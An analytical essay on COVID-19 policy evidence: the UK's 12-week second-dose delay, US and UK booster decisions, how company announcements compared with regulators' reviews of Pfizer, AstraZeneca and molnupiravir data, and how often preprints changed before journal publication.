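Alpha also changed how the UK used its vaccines. On 30 December 2020, the JCVI advised giving as many people as possible a first dose and delaying second doses for up to 12 weeks. By then the MHRA had authorized two vaccines based on large randomized trials, but Pfizer had tested its vaccine with the doses about three weeks apart. In August 2021, the US government announced a plan for third doses before its regulator had assessed them. In both cases, officials had good trials of the vaccines but much weaker evidence for the schedule they chose.

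### Why the JCVI reconsidered

The JCVI had discussed a longer interval a month earlier, on 30 November, before the UK had authorized any vaccine. According to minutes quoted in Whitty's evidence to the inquiry, members heard that a longer interval would double the number of people with one dose in the short term, and that the benefit depended on how long a first dose protected them. They chose 28 days anyway, partly because advising a schedule outside the expected authorization might cause legal problems. They agreed to reconsider if the epidemic changed substantially.

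The Alpha variant changed the UK's plan for second doses. On 21 December, officials from the health department and Downing Street separately asked Van-Tam about delaying second doses, and he told them he was already working on it. The JCVI concluded the next day that people could wait up to 12 weeks for a second dose of either vaccine.

The legal problem remained, because Pfizer's temporary authorization specified a three-week interval. Lim (2024), who chaired the JCVI's work on COVID-19, explains in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that a mass vaccination program could not depart from those terms. The MHRA solved this on 30 December by changing the wording to "at least" three weeks, and Lim says Pfizer and its partner BioNTech agreed to the change. They did not endorse the policy. Whitty and Van-Tam had called Pfizer the previous evening, and Whitty recalls that the company understood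 the public health case but could not support it, probably because it had no data of its own on longer intervals.

The argument for delaying second doses was that vaccine supply was limited. In a letter to doctors, the UK Chief Medical Officers (2020) said the NHS had given a first dose to just over 1 million people, while about 30 million in the priority groups had no protection. Every 1,000 second doses given in January would leave another 1,000 people waiting for their first.

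### Fifty-two percent or 89%

In Pfizer's published trial, 39 people in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group developed COVID-19 between the first and second doses. That gives an efficacy of 1 − 39/82, or 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 68%. But the immune system needs time to respond to a vaccine, so this figure includes early infections that the first dose could not have prevented.

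Public Health England removed them. Its staff gave the new estimate orally at the JCVI's meeting on 22 December, and Public Health England's *Report to JCVI on estimated efficacy of a single dose* (2021) later set out the calculation, using counts that the FDA had published:

| Days since first dose | Total cases, vaccine | Total cases, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 37 | 55 |
| 21 | 39 | 73 |
| 28 | 41 | 97 |

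On days 15 to 21, the vaccine group had only 2 new cases and the placebo group had 18. Allowing for the slightly different sizes of the groups:

efficacy = 1 − (2 ÷ 20,481) ÷ (18 ÷ 20,366) = 89%

The 95% interval was wide, from 52% to 97%, because the estimate depended on just 20 cases. Three more infections in the vaccine group would have reduced the estimate to 72%.

Public Health England chose this window after seeing the results, but it had a good biological reason, and the two groups' case counts had visibly begun to diverge about ten days after the first dose. The agency also estimated efficacy for days 15 to 28, assuming that a second dose given around day 21 would have no effect for a week, and got 91% (74% to 97%). *Should We Delay the Second COVID-19 Vaccine Dose* cites another recalculation, which found an efficacy of 92.6% (69.0% to 98.3%) from the end of the second week until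 the second dose.

Based on these calculations, one dose very likely gave substantial protection in the third week and probably did in the fourth. They provide no evidence about weeks 5 to 12, because by then nearly everyone in the trial had received a second dose. In an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, the government acknowledged that there was no estimate for a single dose beyond 21 days.

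To cover the later weeks, JCVI's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) relied on experience with other vaccines, most of which produce a better response to the second dose after a longer wait. It assumed that protection would fade "in the medium term", but not badly within 12 weeks. It also said there was no strong evidence that the immune responses to the Pfizer and AstraZeneca vaccines would differ substantially, which was a weak argument because hardly anyone had studied whether they did. Experience with older vaccines was an uncertain guide to Pfizer's, which used messenger RNA, a technology no regulator had authorized for a vaccine before.

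### When one dose each beats two for one person

The committee's modelling paper, *Comparison between 1 and 2 dose prioritisation* (2021), started from a simple rule. If everyone has the same risk and protection does not fade, spreading doses more widely prevents more illness whenever:

2 × efficacy of one dose > efficacy of two doses

If two doses are 95% effective, one dose needs to be only 47.5% effective to provide the same total protection from a fixed supply. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 doses. Giving two each to 500 people is equivalent to making 475 people completely immune. Giving one each to 1,000 people is equivalent to making 890 completely immune at the central estimate of 89% efficacy, or 520 at the bottom of its interval. The uncertainty in the estimate was therefore less of a problem, because single doses provide more total protection even at the bottom of the interval.

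But people's risks differed greatly. Over-80s made up about 5% of England's population and 60% of its COVID-19 deaths that autumn. Suppose two doses are 95% effective and the next person in the queue has half the risk of the first. Giving each person one dose then prevents more deaths than giving the first person both only if a single dose is more than 63% effective (95% ÷ 1.5). The lower end of the confidence interval for a single dose is below that.

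Allowing for age, the modellers calculated that if one dose gave 90% of the protection of two, the UK should give about 13.6 million first doses before starting second doses. They added that if it reached this point in under 12 weeks, it would be worth giving the people at highest risk their second doses early. The UK had given about 15 million first doses by mid-February, less than ten weeks into the campaign, yet it largely kept to the longer interval. By then, new evidence had given it a reason to do so for AstraZeneca's vaccine. For Pfizer's, the committee's modelling suggested that the oldest people should have had their second doses sooner.

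### The objections

Pfizer replied, according to The London Economic, that its main trial had tested two doses three weeks apart. The company also said it had no data showing that protection from one dose lasted beyond 21 days. On 4 January, the FDA's leaders called changes to the authorized schedules "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence". They pointed out that almost all participants had received both doses on time, so the single-dose results were based on a very short follow-up. The WHO's vaccine advisers accepted a delay of up to six weeks in exceptional circumstances.

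The British Medical Association, which represents doctors, first objected that cancelling second appointments was unfair to frail patients who had been promised them. In late January it urged Whitty to limit the interval between Pfizer doses to six weeks. Some virologists worried that large numbers of partly protected people would help resistant variants emerge.

In *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme*, Earnshaw and Ramsay (2021) replied on behalf of the officials who supported the JCVI, arguing that every second dose meant one fewer for someone with no protection. Neither side disputed the trial results. The FDA treated the tested schedule as the safe default until there was data on another. But during a shortage, keeping to that schedule also had an untested consequence, because it left millions of older people unvaccinated for longer while Alpha spread.

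*Assessment of Effectiveness of 1 Dose of BNT162b2 Vaccine for SARS-CoV-2 Infection* reported the first data from Israel's vaccination campaign. It found 51% fewer infections on days 13 to 24 after a first dose than in the first 12 days, a reduction well below the JCVI's 89%. People who feel ill tend to postpone vaccination, which would make infections unusually rare in those first days and make the vaccine look less effective than it was. Still, the result was reason to worry that 89% was too high.

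### What happened to the 12-week policy

The best early evidence for a longer interval between doses was for AstraZeneca's vaccine. *Single-dose administration and the influence of the timing of the booster dose* appeared as a preprint at the start of February 2021, and The Lancet published it later that month. It pooled four randomized trials and estimated that one dose was 76% effective from day 22 to day 90 after vaccination. Two doses were 55% effective when given less than six weeks apart and 81% effective (82% in the preprint) when given at least 12 weeks apart.

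The trials randomly assigned people to the vaccine or a comparison injection, but not to a dose interval. Some participants waited longer for their second dose because the original plan was for a single dose or because supplies arrived late, so they may have differed in age or exposure from those with short intervals. The paper called its interval analyses exploratory. The JCVI had seen earlier results from the same trials in December, with 12 cases after one dose and 44 in the comparison group. The Oxford team had also presented its estimates directly to JCVI members. Andrew Pollard, the JCVI's usual chair, had worked on the vaccine and had stood aside from the committee's COVID-19 discussions since May 2020.

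Data on Pfizer's vaccine followed on 22 February. Public Health England had been testing health workers every two weeks, whether or not they had symptoms. DBTH's *First real-world UK data show Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine provides high levels of protection*, a summary from an NHS hospital trust, reported that one dose reduced infections by more than 70% and two doses by 85%. Among over-80s, one dose was 57% effective against symptomatic illness. UKHSA's *COVID-19 analysing first vaccine effectiveness in the UK* (2021) argued that this still supported the policy because protection against severe disease was better.

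A Scottish preprint released the same day supported that claim. It estimated that four to five weeks after a first dose, hospital admissions were 85% lower with Pfizer's vaccine and 94% lower with AstraZeneca's. The journal version in April changed the figures to 91% and 88%, which put Pfizer's vaccine ahead but still supported the case for first doses. Follow-up of older people in England found that protection from one dose lasted beyond six weeks, and the JCVI had no trial data for that later period.

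Against symptomatic illness, however, the JCVI's estimate did not hold up well. In July 2021, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published Public Health England's estimates for Pfizer's vaccine, which make it possible to apply the modellers' simple rule to real-world results:

| Variant | One dose | Two doses | Twice the one-dose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 47.5% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Delta | 35.6% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

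By this measure, spreading the doses was only slightly better against Alpha and clearly worse against Delta. One dose protected much better against hospital admission, which is the stronger defense of the policy. In mid-May, as Delta spread, the JCVI advised shortening the interval to eight weeks for over-50s and others at high risk.

The longer wait also improved the immune response to Pfizer's vaccine, which the committee had expected but could not demonstrate in December. *Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* tested 750 people aged 50 to 89. Among those given Pfizer's vaccine, antibody levels after the second dose were higher in people who had waited 65 to 84 days between doses than in those who had waited 19 to 29 days. National data also suggested that two doses were more effective when given more than six weeks apart. *Immunogenicity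 of standard and extended dosing intervals of BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine* found a similar antibody advantage among health workers. *Antibody responses and correlates of protection in the general population* cautioned that the early UK studies were fairly small or covered particular groups, and that Pfizer's trials had never compared intervals.

Lim cites two later models of how many lives the delay saved. One estimated that it prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths by September 2021. The other, from Imperial College London, estimated that it prevented about 10,100 deaths and 58,000 hospital admissions. Both models compare what happened with a hypothetical campaign that kept to three weeks between doses, so the totals are much less certain than the direction of the effect. Imperial's *Delaying second doses of vaccine reduced COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths* acknowledged that officials had to decide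 without knowing how long protection would last or which variants would appear.

The JCVI's decision turned out well, but when it was made, the evidence was weaker for Pfizer's vaccine than for AstraZeneca's. For AstraZeneca's, the committee had data from trial participants who had waited up to 12 weeks for their second dose. For Pfizer's, it had about two weeks of useful data and a reasonable guess about the next eight or nine. The guess was worth making given the vaccine shortage and how fast the Alpha variant was spreading, especially as the NHS could bring second appointments forward if protection faded. But the committee should have said more plainly that it was guessing. The NHS could also have kept some randomly chosen vaccination centers on the three-week schedule, which would have shown within weeks whether protection was fading faster in people who had to wait.

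### Israel's third doses

On 30 July 2021, Israel began offering a third dose of Pfizer's vaccine to people aged 60 and over. Yinon Bar-On and his colleagues used the health ministry's national database to compare those who had taken it with those who had not. They posted a preprint on 31 August, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their study on 15 September.

The study covered 1,137,804 people who had received their second dose at least five months earlier. From 12 days after the booster, the rate of confirmed infection was lower in the boosted group by a factor of 11.3 (95% interval, 10.4 to 12.3), and the rate of severe illness was lower by a factor of 19.5 (12.9 to 29.5).

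The study was observational, and people who got a booster quickly may have been more careful in other ways. To check for this, the team compared boosted people with themselves 4 to 6 days after the extra dose, when it could have had little effect. On that comparison, infections still fell by a factor of 5.4, or 81%, which is a large benefit. Dividing 11.3 by 5.4 suggests that boosted people were already catching the virus at about half the rate of unboosted people before the booster took effect.

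The short follow-up was a bigger limitation. The data ended on 31 August, so nobody in the study had much more than three weeks of boosted protection. The results gave officials good reason to expect a quick benefit for older people but didn't show whether it would last through the winter.

Boosters also had a much smaller absolute benefit for younger adults. A later study by the same team found similarly large relative reductions in severe illness in people over 60 and people aged 40 to 59, but boosters prevented about 5.4 severe cases per 100,000 person-days in the older group and 0.6 in the younger one. The US debate was largely about whether that smaller benefit justified boosters for everyone.

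### A date before a ruling

On 18 August, nearly two weeks before the Israeli preprint appeared, the White House announced that boosters would be available to American adults from the week of 20 September. People would be eligible eight months after their second dose of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. The country's top health officials said in a joint statement that the plan depended on an FDA evaluation and advice from the CDC's vaccine committee. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting commissioner, signed the statement, publicly backing a start date before her staff had done their review.

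The CDC released three studies that day. In New York State, the vaccines' effectiveness against infection had dropped from 92% to 80% between May and July, and in nursing homes it had fallen from 75% in the spring to 53% in the summer. Effectiveness against hospital admission had barely changed, from 86% in the first 12 weeks after vaccination to 84% in the next 12. Officials said they wanted to act before protection against severe illness weakened too. That was a sensible reason to prepare, but the hospital data did not yet show that most adults needed another dose.

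At the end of August, the FDA confirmed that Marion Gruber, who ran its vaccine office, and her deputy, Philip Krause, would leave in the autumn. News reports linked their departures to frustration over the booster plan, though the agency's announcement did not give that as the reason. On 13 September, both were among 18 scientists who argued in The Lancet that the evidence did not show a need for boosters in the general population. They thought studies of fading protection were easy to misread, because the people vaccinated first differed from those vaccinated later. They also warned that the early benefit seen in Israel might not last and that unnecessary doses could cause side effects and damage confidence in vaccines. They argued that the doses would save more lives if given to unvaccinated people.

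Their argument was strongest for healthy young adults and weaker for older people, because Israel was already reporting more severe illness among older people who had been vaccinated earliest. The point about supply was morally serious, but a dose that an American declined did not automatically go to another country.

### The advisers' votes

The FDA's outside advisers met on 17 September to consider Pfizer's application to offer boosters to everyone aged 16 and over. Pfizer's evidence consisted mainly of antibody results from about 300 people. Israeli officials presented their data at the meeting, but the FDA warned in its briefing document that it had not independently verified the figures. Although the FDA could demand patient-level data from Pfizer, it was depending on another government's summary for the most important evidence.

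The committee voted 16 to 2 against boosters for all, with some members concerned about the rare risk of heart inflammation in young men. It then voted 18 to 0 to support boosters for people over 65 and others at high risk of severe illness. In an informal poll, members also supported including health workers and others likely to encounter the virus at work. The FDA authorized boosters for all these groups on 22 September.

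The CDC's committee met the next day and largely agreed, but it voted 9 to 6 against offering boosters to younger adults solely because of their jobs. Some members thought the category was so broad that it could cover almost anyone. Shortly after midnight, Walensky overruled them and added those workers. She had the authority to do so, and the FDA and its advisers had taken the same position. But there was little direct evidence that a third dose would keep a healthy nurse at work or stop her infecting patients, and Walensky departed from the committee's vote while the CDC was asking the public to trust its process.

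The UK was slower and more selective. On 14 September, the JCVI recommended boosters for over-50s, health workers and people with certain medical conditions, at least six months after their second dose. The JCVI had reviewed trials of the immune response to boosters and data on how well the vaccines were working. Ministers announced the program after receiving the committee's advice.

### Widening eligibility and fading protection

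On 21 October, Pfizer announced better evidence from a placebo-controlled trial in about 10,000 people. There were 5 cases of symptomatic COVID-19 among those who had a booster and 109 among those given a placebo, a reduction of about 96%. Randomization removed the main doubt about the Israeli studies, but the trial's follow-up was also short, and it had too few severe cases to measure protection against severe disease. On 19 November, the FDA and CDC opened boosters to all American adults.

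After Omicron appeared, the CDC advised on 29 November that all adults should have a booster, having previously said only that younger adults could have one. The same day, the JCVI extended its offer to all adults and cut the interval from six months to three. It argued that waiting for data on Omicron risked a late response. Boosters restored much of the protection that the variant had eroded, which made the wider program more useful than the Lancet group had expected. This does not vindicate the White House's timetable, because nobody knew in August that such a variant was coming.

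The benefit also faded, as critics had warned it might. In England, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine followed by a Pfizer booster were 67% effective against symptomatic Omicron illness two to four weeks after the booster, and 46% effective after ten weeks or more. Protection against severe illness lasted longer. The CDC estimated in February 2022 that a third dose was 91% effective against hospital admission with Omicron in the first two months and 78% effective after four months or more. By the end of March, England was offering another dose to people aged 75 and over, and the United States to people aged 50 and over.

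## Company announcements and regulators' review of the data

The public first heard that Pfizer's vaccine worked from a press release by the company selling it. Two regulators' decisions and a journal article followed within about a month. These four documents involved very different amounts of checking, though many people probably saw them as one long announcement. Anyone could read the release and the article, but only regulators could demand the trial's records, inspect the factories and test the vaccine itself.

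### From 94 cases to 170

On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. The figure came from an interim analysis of a trial that was still running (Science News, *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is 90% effective, preliminary trial data show*). The analysis covered 94 cases of COVID-19. Kresge and Griffin (2020) reported that the trial would continue until it reached 164 cases, and that an important safety check was still to come.

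The release did not give the number of cases in each group, but a reader could estimate it. The vaccine and placebo groups were about the same size, so 8 cases on the vaccine and 86 on placebo would give an efficacy of 1 − 8/86, or 91%. With 9 and 85, it would be 89%, so the vaccine group must have had at most 8 cases. A reader could not check that count or see who had fallen ill and how badly.

According to the release, which Turkchem reprinted, the companies had also agreed with the FDA to skip a planned first analysis at 32 cases and wait for at least 62. By the time those discussions ended, there were 94. The result was at least as trustworthy after the change, because an independent committee did the analysis and the larger number of cases made it more reliable.

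The final analysis followed on 18 November. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives 8 cases among 17,411 people on the vaccine and 162 among 17,511 on placebo:

efficacy = 1 − (8 ÷ 17,411) ÷ (162 ÷ 17,511) = 95%

*nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* gives the 95% interval for the vaccine's efficacy as 90.3% to 97.6%. The interval was narrow because the difference between the groups was large. The first announcement had been accurate. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial on 10 December, nine days after the UK authorized the vaccine.

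### Rolling review in the UK

The MHRA normally waits until a company has assembled all its evidence, then takes about 210 days to reach a decision. It authorized Pfizer's vaccine in 58 days. Raine (2025), who led the agency during the pandemic, explains in *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE* that it did this through a "rolling review", in which companies sent in each batch of evidence as soon as it was ready. The MHRA tried to finish its inspections and its assessments of laboratory studies and manufacturing before the main trial results arrived, so that only those results would be left to assess.

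The MHRA received the first efficacy results on 13 November. An expert group on vaccines met seven times during the review. On 30 November, the Commission on Human Medicines, an independent advisory body, recommended a temporary authorization for people aged 16 and over. The MHRA granted it on 1 December, 18 days after receiving the first results, and announced it the next day.

The agency's laboratories had started preparing in mid-2020, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. They learned the manufacturer's test methods so they could check every batch themselves, and they certified the first batch on the day of the authorization. Vaccination began a week later. This work would have been wasted if the trial had failed. Rolling review also took a lot of staff time, because assessors often had to go over the same data again when new results came in.

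Experts commissioned by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) found that the faster process did not make the vaccines less safe or effective. Hallett agreed in April 2026 that the vaccines had gone through rigorous trials and regulatory approval. The process was more independent in practice than in form. A health minister formally made the decision, and the MHRA had to clear its public announcements with ministers, but the minister accepted the commission's advice every time.

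### The FDA's public review

Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November. The agency had asked vaccine developers for at least two months of safety follow-up for half the participants. Roll Call's *FDA authorizes first COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) reports that this request annoyed the White House because it pushed the results past the presidential election. It also quotes experts who thought the requirements were closer to those for full approval than to those for the hydroxychloroquine authorization.

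On 8 December, the FDA (2020) published a briefing document with its own analysis of the trial. Oakes (2020) found that it largely agreed with the companies' account. The briefing also had a section on what was not yet known, and according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, there was "no shortage of unknowns". The most pressing was the risk of severe allergic reactions, after the UK issued a warning on the second day of its vaccination campaign.

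The FDA's outside advisers discussed the data on 10 December in a livestreamed meeting, which Ahmed (2020) called an exercise in transparency that no other regulator matched. They voted 17 to 4 for authorization, with one abstention, and the FDA granted it the next day.

The FDA decided ten days after the UK, but outsiders could see much more of the FDA's reasoning. They could also use the figures, as Public Health England did for its single-dose estimate.

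### What a regulator could do

A regulator can refuse to authorize a product until the company hands over its data, whereas readers of a preprint can only ask for the data behind it. Regulators can also inspect factories and trial sites, attach conditions to an authorization and later revoke it, as the FDA did with hydroxychloroquine.

Regulators used these powers differently. The FDA routinely reruns a company's analysis from patient-level data, while European regulators, including the MHRA, have traditionally relied more on the company's own tables and questioned them closely. Pfizer's trial took place outside the UK, and Raine says that regulators in the host countries were responsible for monitoring such trials.

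The FDA's inspections were limited too. In November 2021, the *BMJ* reported allegations from Brook Jackson, who had briefly worked for a contractor running three of the trial's sites in Texas. She said the contractor had falsified data and been slow to follow up side effects. She had complained to the FDA in September 2020, but the agency inspected only nine of the trial's 153 sites, none of them the contractor's. The FDA said it had full confidence in the trial data. The allegations were a good reason to inspect the contractor's sites, although leaving those sites out would hardly have changed the efficacy figure. They had enrolled about 1,000 people, who at the trial's average rate would have accounted for about four of the 170 cases.

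No review could have found a side effect too rare to appear in the trial. If a trial gives a vaccine to *n* people and nobody has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, or about one in 7,000 for the roughly 21,700 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial. AstraZeneca's trials recorded no cases of a rare type of blood clot in the brain, but cases appeared after millions of people had been vaccinated. In spring 2021, the UK advised offering adults under 30, and then those under 40, a different vaccine where possible. Because trials can miss such rare side effects, the MHRA required companies to keep monitoring safety after authorization.

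### AstraZeneca's two averages

On 23 November 2020, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 70% effective on average. The average combined people who had received two full doses with people who had received a half dose followed by a full one. The Lancet published the details on 8 December:

| Doses | Cases on vaccine | Cases in comparison group | Efficacy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62% (41% to 76%) |
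| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90% (67% to 97%) |
| Combined | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70% (55% to 81%) |

The 70% figure depended on how many people were in each group. If the groups had been the same size, the average would have been about 76%, although the vaccine would have been no better. The company's release gave the 62% and 90% figures, but it did not explain that the half doses came from a discrepancy in measuring the vaccine's strength, or that nobody over 55 had received one. Those facts came out over the following days. People given the half dose had also typically waited longer for their second dose, which may have been the real reason for their better result.

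The UK government said AstraZeneca had been sending data to the MHRA since September, so the agency had much more to work with than the press release. On 30 December, it authorized only the regimen with two full doses. That regimen had shown 62% efficacy, so anyone relying on the headline figure of 70% would have overestimated its protection.

The second dispute began on 22 March 2021, when AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that this figure was based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants. Late that night, the trial's independent monitoring board told US officials that the company might have used outdated information. In a very unusual step, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the complaint public within hours.

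The data in AstraZeneca's announcement stopped at 17 February, but the review board had seen later cases. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board put the efficacy at between 69% and 74%. Advisory Board's *NIAID* (2021) reports AstraZeneca's reply that its figures came from a pre-planned interim analysis. That was a reasonable defense of the analysis, but a poor reason to leave out newer results that the company knew the board had.

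On 25 March, AstraZeneca announced an updated efficacy figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The trial had assigned two people to the vaccine for every one on placebo, so the first announcement implies about 42 cases on the vaccine and 99 on placebo, and the second about 62 and 128. Among the 49 new cases, the vaccine was therefore about 66% effective, although this estimate is rough because the published percentages are rounded. The journal article that September gave 74%.

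A health minister would probably have made the same decision at 79% efficacy as at 74%. The episode did more harm to trust in the vaccine. Anthony Fauci, the government's chief infectious-disease adviser, still thought it was likely to be very good, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. Only people with access to the unpublished cases could have caught the problem so quickly. The FDA never authorized the vaccine.

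### Molnupiravir

AstraZeneca's headline figures changed by a few percentage points. The figures for molnupiravir, an antiviral pill made by Merck and Ridgeback Biotherapeutics, changed much more, and this time a regulator had acted before they changed.

On 1 October 2021, the companies announced that molnupiravir roughly halved the risk of hospital admission or death among people with mild or moderate COVID-19 who were at risk of becoming seriously ill. Merck said the interim analysis covered 775 patients who had joined the trial by 5 August. The independent monitoring committee had recommended that the trial stop recruiting because the results were so good. On 4 November, the MHRA became the first regulator in the world to authorize the drug.

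The full results came 22 days later. MSD (2021), the name Merck uses outside North America, reported that the drug reduced the risk by 30%. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones shows what happened to the patients who joined later:

| Patients | Admitted or died on molnupiravir | Admitted or died on placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | 28 of 385 (7.3%) | 53 of 377 (14.1%) | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.80) |
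| Later patients | 20 of 324 (6.2%) | 15 of 322 (4.7%) | 1.33 (0.69 to 2.54) |
| All patients | 48 of 709 (6.8%) | 68 of 699 (9.7%) | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.99) |

Among the later patients, those on molnupiravir did slightly worse than those on placebo. There were only 35 hospital admissions or deaths among them, so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that the drug was harmful. Physician's Weekly linked the weaker results to the spread of the Delta variant, but that does not readily explain why the placebo group did so much better than before.

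Part of the explanation is probably that the results favored the drug by chance when the trial stopped recruiting, and the estimated benefit shrank as later patients' results came in. The interim confidence interval had included a risk reduction as small as 20%. Doctors would have needed to treat about 15 people to prevent one hospital admission or death based on the interim figures, and about 34 based on the full figures.

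Merck (2021) argued that the interim analysis was the definitive test of efficacy because the trial had met the target set in advance. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the company timed the analysis to get a favourable result. But the MHRA needed the best available estimate of efficacy to decide who should take the drug. Recruitment had ended by early October and the trial followed each patient for 29 days, so the agency could have expected much fuller results within weeks. Waiting would have done patients very little harm, because the NHS did not start offering molnupiravir until 16 December.

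The FDA waited for the full results. Its advisers reviewed them on 30 November and voted 13 to 10 that molnupiravir's benefits outweighed its risks. Pink Sheet's *Divided US FDA AdComm Backs Molnupiravir Authorization But Wants More Studies* reports that many of them were reluctant and asked for further trials. Some worried about possible harm during pregnancy. On 23 December, the FDA authorized the drug only for high-risk adults who could not get or take another treatment.

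The MHRA might well have authorized molnupiravir on the full data too, since a 30% reduction is useful for people at high risk with few alternatives. But because it acted on the interim results, it announced a much larger benefit than the full data showed. The government ordered 480,000 courses in October, before the authorization, and another 1.75 million in December, after the full results were public.

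The UK government did make one very good decision when it offered molnupiravir to a wider group of patients through a randomized trial called PANORAMIC. The trial enrolled about 25,000 people, most of them vaccinated. Roughly 0.8% were hospitalized or died whether or not they took the drug, but those who took it reported recovering several days sooner. In February 2023, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against authorizing molnupiravir.

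### The missing raw data

Regulators could check trial data that was still unavailable to outside scientists. In January 2022, Peter Doshi, Fiona Godlee and Kamran Abbasi argued in the *BMJ* that companies should immediately release anonymized patient-level data from their vaccine and drug trials. Pfizer had said it would not consider requests for its trial data until May 2025. The *BMJ* editors pointed to the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled at great expense before independent researchers obtained the full trial reports and found the benefits much less impressive.

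Doshi had already shown that outsiders could scrutinize a trial using partial data, but also that such data could mislead them. The FDA's briefing mentioned 3,410 people in Pfizer's trial with suspected but unconfirmed COVID-19: 1,594 on the vaccine and 1,816 on placebo. Adding them to the confirmed cases would reduce the vaccine's estimated efficacy to about 19%, so he asked for the trial records. But many other infections cause a cough or fever, and a COVID-19 vaccine would not prevent them, so counting every suspected case would make even a perfect vaccine appear to work poorly. National data from Israel and England soon showed far more protection than 19%, although outsiders still had not seen the trial records.

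Nobody could have been sure in December 2020 how well the vaccines would perform, so their later performance does not answer the complaint. Governments with a strong regulator needed public data less, but many smaller countries had to rely on the FDA, the MHRA or the WHO. Companies had a legitimate reason to protect participants' privacy, and preparing the records for release would have taken time, but neither reason justified a wait of more than four years. When a group of scientists and doctors sued for the FDA's files on Pfizer's vaccine, the agency offered to release 500 pages a month, and in January 2022 a federal judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month.

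## How often COVID-19 preprints held up

Dexamethasone, ivermectin and the Alpha variant are well-known cases, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary preprint held up. Several research teams have compared large numbers of preprints with their later journal versions to find out. Most papers changed little. When a change was relevant to official guidance, though, officials usually did not update it.

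### Six hundred preprints in two government digests

The most direct evidence comes from *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints*, a study by Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues presented at the Peer Review Congress in 2025. They collected 600 preprints cited in two US government digests between February 2020 and September 2021. The digests were the Department of Homeland Security's Master Question List, which summarized what scientists knew about the virus, and a weekly COVID-19 report from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, part of the CDC.

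Software matched each sentence in the preprint abstracts with its counterpart in the journal abstracts and flagged 10,483 differences. The researchers then judged which differences were significant, whether the journal version would have led to different guidance, and whether officials had updated the guidance.

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Preprints cited in the digests | 600 |
| Published in a journal during the study period | 486 |
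| Abstract changed in a way that could affect guidance | 105 |
| Change affected the guidance actually given | 44 |
| Guidance updated | 9 |

The 105 papers included changes to findings on treatments, public health measures, the basic features of the epidemic and how well vaccines worked against variants. For 61 of them, the change did not affect the guidance. Usually the guidance was too general to depend on the detail that had changed. In other cases officials had already taken a cautious position because their sources disagreed, so they did not alter it when one paper changed.

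The 44 papers that affected guidance were about 7% of those cited, which is a fairly low error rate for unreviewed research in an emergency. Officials did much worse at updating their guidance. Even if all nine updates concerned those 44 papers, officials left the guidance citing at least 35 of them uncorrected.

Both findings are approximate. The software checked only abstracts, so it would have missed a change in a table or a subgroup result. The 114 preprints without a journal version could not be compared, and some may have been among the weakest. Some journal articles may also have appeared too late for the editions the team examined. Both digests summarized research for other people to use, so a mistake in them did not necessarily lead to a bad decision.

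### What changed on the way to a journal

Other teams studied preprints whether or not a government had cited them. In *Robustness of evidence reported in preprints during peer review*, Nelson, Ye and colleagues (2022) compared 1,606 estimates from the first preprint versions of 100 papers with the journal articles. The papers covered topics such as the fatality rate and the reproduction number. Estimates that appeared in both versions changed by 6% on average, with no general tendency to rise or fall, and 11% of the preprint estimates were missing from the journal articles.

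They also reported a correlation of more than 0.99 between the preprint and journal figures. But their data ranged from tiny fractions to case counts in the hundreds of thousands or more, so the correlation would still be close to 1 even if many estimates differed by a factor of two. The 6% average is more informative, although it can hide a few large changes. The largest were in estimates of how many people had been infected.

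In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022), four readers compared 184 preprint abstracts with their published versions and counted a change as major if a main conclusion was clearly different. They found major changes in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Only one paper in the sample contradicted its preprint.

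Four more teams compared studies of patients, treatments or prevention, with one looking only at drug trials: Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*; Bero, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-sectional study of preprints and final journal publications from COVID-19 studies*; Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*; and Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* also reviewed trials posted in 2021.

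| Study | Papers compared | Some difference in reporting or results | Main conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139, various designs | 30% | 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 87 on COVID-19, various designs | 76% (abstract) | 17% |
| Bero and colleagues | 67, various designs | 66% | Not measured |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies, just over half on COVID-19 | 19% (main result) | 4% |
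| *Comparison of Preprint Postings* | 119 trials | 55% | 2% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 trials | 26% | None |

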